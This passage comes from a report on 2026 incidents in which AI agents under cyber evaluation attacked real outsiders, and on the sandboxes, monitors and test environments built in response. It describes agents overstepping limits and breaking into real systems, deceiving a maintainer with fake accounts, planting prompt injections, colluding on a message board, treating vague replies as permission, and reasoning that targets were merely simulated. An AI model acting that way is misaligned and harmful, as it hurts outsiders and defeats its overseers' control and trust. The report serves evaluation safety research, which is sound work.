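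Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent then used a fake account to discredit him. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

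The agent also emailed malware to two people, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to find. Planting those instructions was prompt injection by the agent being tested, which few threat models for agent tests include.

UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. That is fair if harm means stolen data or damaged systems, but the maintainer still had to deal with a deception campaign, and an invented person publicly contradicted a student who was right. The institute also acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, with no technical barrier in place.

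The out-of-scope activity began on 25 July, but the security team didn't notice it until the morning of the 28th, when an alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

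UK AISI offers several explanations. The agent kept looking for ways to reach a hard objective, and some of those it found involved deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt made this worse because it led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits. The institute had also allowed open internet access without monitoring the test, and it hadn't told the agents to stay away from outsiders because it didn't think models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

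The faulty prompts can't fully explain the out-of-scope actions, because the agent also took such actions in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Comparing how often it did so with faulty and correct prompts would give some idea of how much the faulty prompts contributed.

### What nine runs in 43 can show

The run counts give these rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Share of runs |
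|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

A company that uses one of these models shouldn't expect it to attack strangers in a fifth of its tasks, or even 3%. The agents had been told to break into something, their misuse filters were off, and some believed the task was impossible by legitimate means. No customer can buy the models in that configuration. Each run was also a long, autonomous attempt at a hard problem, very different from a request to summarise a report.

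The comparison between models looks more reliable because they faced the same challenge. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to going out of scope and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But 43 runs are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5's rate would be about 11% to 35%.

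But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. An agent that might have stayed in scope on its own could therefore have gone out of scope because of what an earlier one left behind. Risky Bulletin suggests that this probably happened in the single GPT-5.6 Sol run. If so, that run was partly caused by Mythos 5's behaviour, and the nine Mythos 5 runs may reflect far fewer than nine separate decisions to attack outsiders.

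The absence of out-of-scope runs among the other five models is weaker evidence than it appears, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that went out of scope as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of staying in scope in all of nine independent runs.

### Six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It counts these as three incidents because four of the runs involved the same company.

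All six took place in tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false. In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company properly, found the real one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised at some point that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

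In the second incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used passwords stolen from that company to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

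Neither of the two organisations Anthropic was able to reach had noticed anything, so a tester that relies on complaints from outsiders would have missed both incidents.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while UK AISI's ten in 122 is about one in twelve. This roughly 1,900-fold difference is very weak evidence of how much more likely UK AISI's agents were to misbehave.

The main problem with comparing the two rates is that their denominators differ. All 122 of UK AISI's runs had internet access and used closely related tasks. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude *could* have obtained access, across many kinds of test, and most of its cyber evaluations have no internet connection, so the agent has no opportunity to attack an outsider online. A fair comparison would need the number of runs that were actually connected by mistake, and ideally the number in which the agent discovered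 the connection.

UK AISI also counted failed attempts, such as the code that the maintainer refused, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. UK AISI's total might be close to zero by Anthropic's standard.

Anthropic's search was incomplete as well. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it. The total is now seven runs, but dividing seven by 141,006 would give an incorrect rate, because the seventh run was not among the 141,006. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about the number of incidents, but 481 million would be an even worse denominator for the rate, since most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

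### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes with restricted internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used flaws in a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

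The best figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

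Most of the trouble began with impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. METR explains that some were impossible by accident, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. The agents could easily work out the flag without doing the task, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

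The other two cases had the same feature. Some of UK AISI's prompts made the challenge look impossible to solve by legitimate means, and in two of Anthropic's incidents the agent turned to real companies after failing to reach the fictional one. An impossible task in a test of ability wastes money and lowers the score. It is also a hazard if the agent can reach outsiders, so testers should check that each task has a solution before they connect the agent to outside systems.

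Social influence also mattered. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that had doubts about unauthorised access and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message, which it treated as permission. Other agents refused to take part. Testers who ran each agent alone would have learned little about how it behaved among hundreds of others.

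The agents did limited damage at Hugging Face. In its July notice, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a small set of internal datasets and several credentials. The agents also took over a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the platform itself was never compromised and that the customer had left the application exposed.

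OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service. The people handling the outage didn't know about the message board, and OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI made the connection a day later.

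### What the threat models left out

UK AISI's threat model covered a malicious user. The institute wanted to know what a skilled attacker could do with these models, so it gave the agents the access such an attacker would have. The threat model didn't account for harm the agents themselves might cause, or for the need to protect the public. UK AISI admits that it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

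Testers who give an agent an attacker's access also need to give it the limits a professional tester would have, starting with a list of permitted targets. UK AISI didn't rule out attacks on outsiders, and none of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems were in scope. These omissions are easy to understand, because the agent in a capability test stands in for the attacker, so inventive attacks look like a good result.

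Anthropic's precautions depended on the agents having no internet access, which nobody had checked thoroughly enough. The company also relied on the scenario being invented, but that does not protect a real company that happens to have the same name as a fictional one. Anthropic acknowledges in its July account that a test with only fictional targets may seem low-risk.

OpenAI did treat the agent as something to contain, and it had tested the sandbox. But it designed its precautions for agents working alone and didn't allow for hundreds of them pooling their discoveries. It also left out protections that its customers routinely get. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it didn't do so in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

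### Configuration errors or new behaviour

These cases can be read as ordinary mistakes by testers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that UK AISI had accidentally attacked other companies while running models with their safety filters off, which puts the responsibility on the institute. In July, Anthropic likewise called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Good evidence supports both readings. If UK AISI had blocked access to GitHub, or Irregular's environment had been offline as intended, the agents couldn't have harmed anyone outside.

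These incidents are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the models were, though some commentators suspected this, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did, a student with no stake in the matter exposed the GitHub attack, and UK AISI does not sell models.

The configuration alone doesn't explain how an agent behaves in a test, because models differ a great deal in the same configuration. Anthropic restarted the UK AISI case from one point in the transcript and let several models continue. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

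However, these replays start partway through a run, like the threat snapshots in b3, so the percentages don't measure the chance of an attack over a full run. The other models started from a situation that Mythos 5 had created and that they might never have reached themselves.

Anthropic found a similar difference with a new test, modelled on its own incidents, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Containment is somewhat less likely to be needed with a newer model, but 30% is still too high for a tester to do without it.

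Configuration makes a large difference even when the model stays the same. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. The experiments use different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the model or the configuration matters more. But either can change the result on its own, so I think both sides of the dispute are right.

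By September, Anthropic had largely accepted this view. It still held that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now also blamed the models for pursuing the task recklessly and for biased reasoning, by which it meant interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In October, UK AISI (2026) also published work on how alignment failures had contributed, while insisting that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

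The behaviour was only partly new. Anthropic had described milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, and researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems cheat on tasks when cheating earns a reward. Deceiving a real maintainer over several days and mounting a joint attack with hundreds of agents both go well beyond that. Anthropic stressed in September that Claude had not coordinated with other agents or hidden evidence in its four incidents. The same Mythos 5 model did both in UK AISI's test, which Anthropic's assessment did not cover.

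### Whether the agents knew their targets were real

An agent that knowingly attacks a real person has a more serious fault than one that mistakes the person for part of the exercise, and a clearer prompt may not fix that fault. In August, UK AISI could not say when its agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional.

METR's evidence is fairly clear that OpenAI's agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task. It also indicates that they joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

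Anthropic's agents are harder to judge. In its July report, the company accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. It later decided that it shouldn't have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw individual pieces of evidence from the PyPI run without the rest of the transcript. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The model's internal activity provided weak evidence in the same direction.

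Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, since it kept attacking in most of the repeats.

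Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the UK AISI case in simulated copies of the original test. They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. Models from other developers showed a similar pattern less strongly. According to The Indian Express, the model attacked no less often when told in the summary that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. All of the model's unsound arguments favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas an honestly confused model should also make some mistakes in the other direction.

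This is good evidence of biased reasoning, but the copies were simulations, so a model that concluded its target was simulated was correct, even if its argument was bad. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence anyway. That seems right for a tester deciding how much containment to use, since a mistake could harm outsiders. The behaviour is less convincing as evidence of what the agent believed in July. Kumari writes that Mythos 5 continued despite recognising that it could harm a real person, but UK AISI's experiments on this point used the copies.

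Testers can see that an agent is uploading a file to a public website even if they can't tell whether it believes its own explanation. When Anthropic ran its new reasoning monitors on the old incidents, they missed the PyPI case because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

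The two October studies of the UK AISI case come from the body that ran the test and the company that built the model. Each organisation has a reason to favour one explanation over the other, although both criticised themselves. In August, UK AISI said it intended to have METR review the case independently and was still deciding the scope. METR's study of the OpenAI case shows how much the terms of a review can matter. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, could remove non-public information, and couldn't let the investigators query the main model involved. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, but it had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR at least eight weeks and broad access to transcripts and staff to review Anthropic's own four incidents.

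## Test environments that imitate the live world

In the incidents of 2026, the internet connection that gave agents something realistic to act on also let them reach outsiders. Testers build imitation environments to keep the realism without letting agents reach anyone outside the test. Software inside the environment answers every request the agent sends, so the agent sees what looks like an ordinary shop or mailbox. The software also records what the agent has done, so an item in the basket is still there at the checkout. Nothing connects the environment to the outside, so an order for a hundred chairs is only recorded in a test database.

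### Google's private copy of the web

Chrome's auto browse feature uses an agent to visit websites, click and fill in forms for the user. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, published in November 2026, describes the closed environment of thousands of simulated websites where the company tests the feature. Google's engineers need agents to repeatedly perform thousands of actions across hundreds of sites, with every run starting from the same clean state. They consider the public web unsuitable because it keeps changing and because an agent with unrestricted access can do harm.

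In one example, a user asks the agent to go to their YouTube account and download the latest episode of a podcast. The user gives no web address, so the agent has to work out that it needs www.youtube.com. It opens that address in a copy of Chrome running in a sandbox. The sandbox intercepts the connection before it reaches the internet and redirects it to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real site. The proxy returns a generated page, and the agent continues the task.

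Chrome would normally refuse to load such a page. Criminals also intercept connections and serve false pages, so browsers check each site's certificate, a digital proof of its identity. Google's proxy creates a certificate for each site the agent visits. The sandboxed browser accepts these certificates because the engineers have configured it to trust Google's test authority. An outside attacker would already need administrator rights to do the same on a user's computer.

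Other agents build the test websites. A person describes what the agent under test should be able to do, such as buy something from an online shop. A research agent turns this into a specification, which might include product filters, a basket that keeps its contents, coupon codes and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then use the site through a browser, checking whether forms reject invalid entries, whether the code produces errors and whether pages display properly on different screens. They report faults to the builder and check the site again after repairs, which can introduce new faults.

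These checks show that a site works, but not that it resembles a real one. A generated shop could pass them all and still lack the anti-bot defences and verification steps that stopped agents in ClawBench.

Using real addresses also makes containment more important. If the proxy fails while an agent is visiting an invented address, the browser will usually show an error. But if the address is www.youtube.com and the sandbox has any route to the internet, the agent could reach the real YouTube. Anthropic had a similar problem when its fictional target shared a name with a real company's domain. The safe arrangement is to give the sandbox no route out, so that a broken proxy stops the test.

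### What gave the test away

Google's engineers intercepted real web addresses instead of putting every generated site under one test domain, which would have been the simplest design. The test domain would have had an address containing words like "fake-sandbox-sites", and the engineers would have had to tell the agent to go there. They found that such instructions easily made models suspect a test.

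Static or half-finished sites were another clue that agents were in a test, and agents often noticed them, so Google made the sites interactive and had them store earlier actions. According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome's AI agents* (2026), engineers at first chose which attack to plant by adding a setting to the page's address, but models often spotted the odd text and concluded that they were in a test. The engineers moved the setting into a part of the web request that doesn't appear in the address, and the server now inserts the attack into the page.

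Testers can remove only the clues they find, and a model that no longer mentions being in a test may still suspect it.

A browser agent also sees less of its surroundings than an agent with a command line. In April 2026, UK AISI reported running OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Even a perfect copy of a website such as YouTube would not have hidden this information.

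Criminals can also exploit a model's tendency to accept that it is in a simulation. Mediasat reports that a hacking group called Aur0ra kept telling the coding agent Cursor that its malicious operations were only a simulation in a test environment. Developers therefore have reason to want agents that behave the same way whether or not a situation looks like a test to them, even if testers never build a perfect imitation of the live world.

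### A thousand attacks a day

Google mainly uses Mirror Dimension to test protections against prompt injection. Because Google controls the server, its engineers can put hostile instructions in a page's text, in an image or in the labels that screen readers use, at any step of a task. For example, an agent might browse three harmless pages and encounter the attack on the fourth.

A security engineer working by hand can write and test a few dozen attacks a day. With the automated system, each engineer can produce and test more than 1,000 variants a day, over 30 times as many. These figures come from Google and count attacks produced rather than weaknesses found, so hundreds of the variants could be rewordings of the same idea.

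Trying more variants would still help find rare weaknesses. Suppose one variant in 1,000 gets past the agent's protections, and the variants succeed or fail independently. An engineer who tries 36 variants in a day has about a 3.5% chance of finding one that works, compared with about 63% for an engineer who tries 1,000. Rewordings of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

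### Cutting the connection

UK AISI changed its test environments after its agents acted against real people in July 2026. It first paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The institute reported on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs tasks and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency, supported the work.

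The three changes address the open access, late detection and faulty prompts in July. By October the institute could resume most of its evaluations, and it described the work so far as a first phase.

UK AISI does not claim that the new arrangements remove the risk. In September, the institute warned that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

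OpenAI went further on internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said the responsible approach for now is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes with restricted privileges inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI also monitors the models because it concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

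Anthropic now requires similar precautions of outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* lists isolated computers with no internet access by default, a security check before testing begins, and supervision throughout. Anthropic itself uses a classifier that can stop a test when a model tries to escape.

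Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss one escape in 100, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. If the same configuration mistake disables both, the second layer adds no protection. Testers should therefore use harmless test traffic to check each layer with the others switched off before they put an agent in the environment.

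Removing internet access also changes what a test measures. Testers have to supply copies of the tools that agents would normally download, and an agent may fail a task it could otherwise have done because the testers left out a tool it needs.

### A simulated attack on a software project

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, UK AISI used an imitation environment to test whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. The worst behaviour from July was an attempt at such an attack on a real GitHub project by an agent running on a different model.

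Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a test with no internet access and with the model's cyber classifiers turned off. The model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. In its attacks, it chose a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit the code. It first made harmless contributions to gain trust, and it used other fake identities to post supportive comments. The simulated reviewer then approved the malicious code.

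GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Nobody had asked the models to attack the software. UK AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited permitted targets to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack, according to Help Net Security.

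In some runs, the model recognised that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The model often asked for permission, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

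I think the permission requests make the 29.2% rate harder to apply to ordinary use. A human supervisor might have said no, and we can't tell from the published rate whether the model would have obeyed. A test with three possible replies (yes, no and "use your best judgement") would distinguish an agent that ignores its supervisor from one that takes advantage of a vague answer.

### What the 29.2% can show

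UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the result. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. Suppose it believes this in a share s of the runs. If it completes the attack at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the rest, the overall rate is

r = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

The testers observe r, the overall attack rate, but b, the attack rate when the model doesn't suspect a simulation, is closer to what they want to know about deployment. If the model was suspicious in 20% of runs, b could be anything from 11.5%, if it attacked in all of those runs, to 36.5%, if it attacked in none of them. If it was suspicious in half of the runs, b could be anything from zero to 58.4%. The testers need a good estimate of s, the share of runs in which the model was suspicious, to narrow the range, but the model's written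 reasoning may reveal only some of its suspicions.

The comparison between models has the same difficulty. If GPT-6 Astra recognises simulations better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and attacks more readily when it thinks nobody can be hurt, better recognition could explain part of the gap in their attack rates. The rate also depends on ability, not just willingness, because it counts only completed attacks. A weaker model that tried just as often but wrote code that didn't work would score lower.

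Chance is a smaller worry. If both models had the same number of runs, the fewest that would produce both percentages is 48 each, with 14 completed attacks by GPT-6 Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals would then be about 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%, so the difference would probably be real, but its size would be uncertain.

Whatever the model believed, it broke the instructions of the test and showed that it has the skills to complete this kind of attack, at least against a simulated reviewer. UK AISI counts breaking the instructions as a failure even if simulation awareness influenced the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success in a test proves that a model has a capability, but that it is unclear how far the capability carries over to another setting. From its transcripts and the earlier incidents,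 UK AISI concludes only that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

### Opposite results from OpenAI

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a version of ExploitGym to measure whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The table shows the results, reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, beside UK AISI's.

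| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the permitted scope | 48.2% | 0.0% |

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, although the company included some of them in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. A reader who saw only the announcement would have thought the problem was solved.

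Both results could be accurate, because the tests present different temptations. A model might have learned not to touch an obvious forbidden target but still reason its way into a long campaign against an outside project. It might also recognise more easily that OpenAI's test is a test. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what can be concluded from its alignment tests.

The company also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. In it, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is probably a better guide to everyday coding than a staged hacking exercise, but few of its tasks are likely to combine failure, hacking and outside software as UK AISI's test did. A developer who wants a coding assistant could therefore reasonably give the simulation more weight than an institute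 about to run another cyber evaluation would.

### People, history and unfamiliar services

UK AISI's simulated reviewer approved malicious code that a real maintainer had refused in a similar attack in July. According to МирТесен's *GPT-6 Astra сильнее других моделей OpenAI склонна к несанкционированным действиям*, the institute ran the test with Petri, a tool in which another language model simulates the scenario. A simulated reviewer may be too trusting, or too suspicious if its model was trained on many accounts of such attacks. During the July attack, a student with no role in the task also warned the maintainer. Testers could simulate someone like him, but they would probably think to do so only after such a person had appeared in real life.

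Long relationships are difficult to imitate because closed tests usually start from a clean state, which makes runs comparable but removes anything that would build up from one run to the next. In live settings, a maintainer may come to trust a contributor after years of good work, and regular customers at Anthropic's office shop learned from one another which discounts they could get. Testers can write a false history into the environment, for example by filling a mailbox with old messages, but the agent then reads about the relationship without having taken part in it.

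An agent may also try to use a service that the testers didn't build. If it visits an unplanned site in a generated web, it can only get an error or a hastily invented page, and either might make it suspect a test. An environment run by a language model can improvise a reply from almost any service, but the reply may be wrong, like the flight confirmation that a simulated customer invented in the Singapore and Korea study. Testers have to choose between accurate copies of a few services and less reliable imitations of many.

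UK AISI met several of these limits in Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the research part of the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The agents faced automated protection but no security staff who might notice them and respond. UK AISI had also weakened the target by switching off some of Windows' built-in defences because they didn't work well on the simulated computers.

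Other simplifications may have made the task harder. Zero Energy had no real users to trick and none of the old, forgotten systems that attackers often exploit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A company can't tell from the success rate alone whether its own network would be easier or harder to break into.

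### Cost, upkeep and attacks nobody planned

Running an agent on Zero Energy costs much less than building the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Success rates on this range therefore can't show whether another model is more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, although time and cost might.

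A configuration mistake in the range gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended, so the test measured what an agent can do once it has a foothold rather than whether it can break in. The mistake harmed nobody, because UK AISI ran all the tests without internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute will strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

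The need for upkeep is harder to notice with generated websites. When a real shop redesigns its checkout, a live test of that checkout may fail, so the testers know to update it. A generated copy of the old checkout keeps working, so agents' scores on it can stay high while it becomes a worse imitation. Google's site-building agents should make replacements easier to build, but somebody still has to notice that a site is out of date.

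Builders also tend to test the failures they already know about. Google's engineers choose where to plant hostile instructions, and UK AISI based its September simulation on an attack that had already happened. Such tests are good for checking whether a new model repeats an old failure. UK AISI says it is also necessary to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and that how to do so remains an urgent open question.

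Testers can partly address this by setting a goal without planning the route to it. Zero Energy had no planted path to the research network, so the agents had to find their own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a closed test, FrontierCyber, that uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaw. Real products contain mistakes that the testers don't know about, so an agent can surprise the testers without touching anyone else's system. GPT-6 Astra improved substantially on FrontierCyber's easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the most difficult group.

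Putting real components in a sandbox works less well for testing how an agent treats people. Testers can buy a commercial server and run it there, but they need human participants to get unscripted human reactions. They can keep the websites and accounts simulated and ask consenting people to play the customers, colleagues or code reviewers. This costs more than using a second language model, and people who know they are in a study may be more patient or more suspicious than usual. But participants can still object, misunderstand or change their minds in ways the builders didn't plan.

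## Consent, law and official guidance for live tests

Volunteers who play customers or code reviewers know that they are in a test, but a live test can also affect people who have never heard of it. The system's owner can authorise the test but can't consent for the users whose data the system holds, the suppliers whose software and servers it depends on, or strangers whom the agent might contact.

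Suppose the small company wants to test its email assistant. The director can let testers send hostile messages to the employee's mailbox. But the firm that hosts the company's mail has to agree before anyone attacks its servers, and the director can't consent on a customer's behalf to receiving a fraudulent invoice from the assistant as an experiment.

Authorisation is permission to use a computer system, and testers who lack it may be committing a crime. Consent is a person's agreement to be involved, and testers can lack it even when they are authorised to use every system they access.

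### Rules of engagement

Security firms have dealt with authorisation for decades. In a penetration test, an owner hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. The two sides first agree on rules of engagement. A column in SC Media lists the usual terms: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials the testers may use, when they must stop, their duty to tell the owner if they find live data, and what happens to the evidence afterwards.

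Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) applied such terms to AI agents in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten security professionals and several agents looked for weaknesses in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 computers and other devices on 12 subnets (sections of a network). The researchers had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other models that can run in parallel, and a separate module tries to reproduce each weakness before reporting it.

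The tests could target only the 12 subnets, not the rest of the university's infrastructure, outside vendors or cloud providers. The rules also prohibited phishing and causing service outages, permanent data loss or account lockouts. The university's disclosure policy gave legal protection to testers who followed it. A researcher watched every agent session in real time, while the university's IT staff watched the network. They could stop an agent by killing its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection.

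The better of two ARTEMIS versions found nine valid weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. However, 18% of its reports were invalid, whereas eight of the professionals had all of theirs accepted. The study's abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the weaker version, which came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

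The two agent frameworks, ARTEMIS and the simpler CyAgent, also differed much more on the live network than on a closed benchmark. On Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks when run in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, where testers earned points for the difficulty and severity of their findings, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. These scores are rough because each comes from a single run, but a gap this large is a good argument for using a real network to test how well an agent performs on one.

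The safeguards made the test less realistic because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The scores therefore don't show whether ARTEMIS could evade a security team.

Lin and colleagues observed no out-of-scope activity, but only five of the ranked agent runs produced any findings. If agents went out of scope in a third of such runs, there would still be about a 13% chance that all five stayed in scope. The models also date from 2025, and UK AISI's experience in July 2026 shows why testers shouldn't assume that newer models will behave as well.

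The professionals gave informed consent, and an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, approved the study. The ethics statement doesn't mention asking the network's users for consent. Yet one professional found a service that listed all computer science students and staff, including their home addresses, and a directory that exposed 27,000 users.

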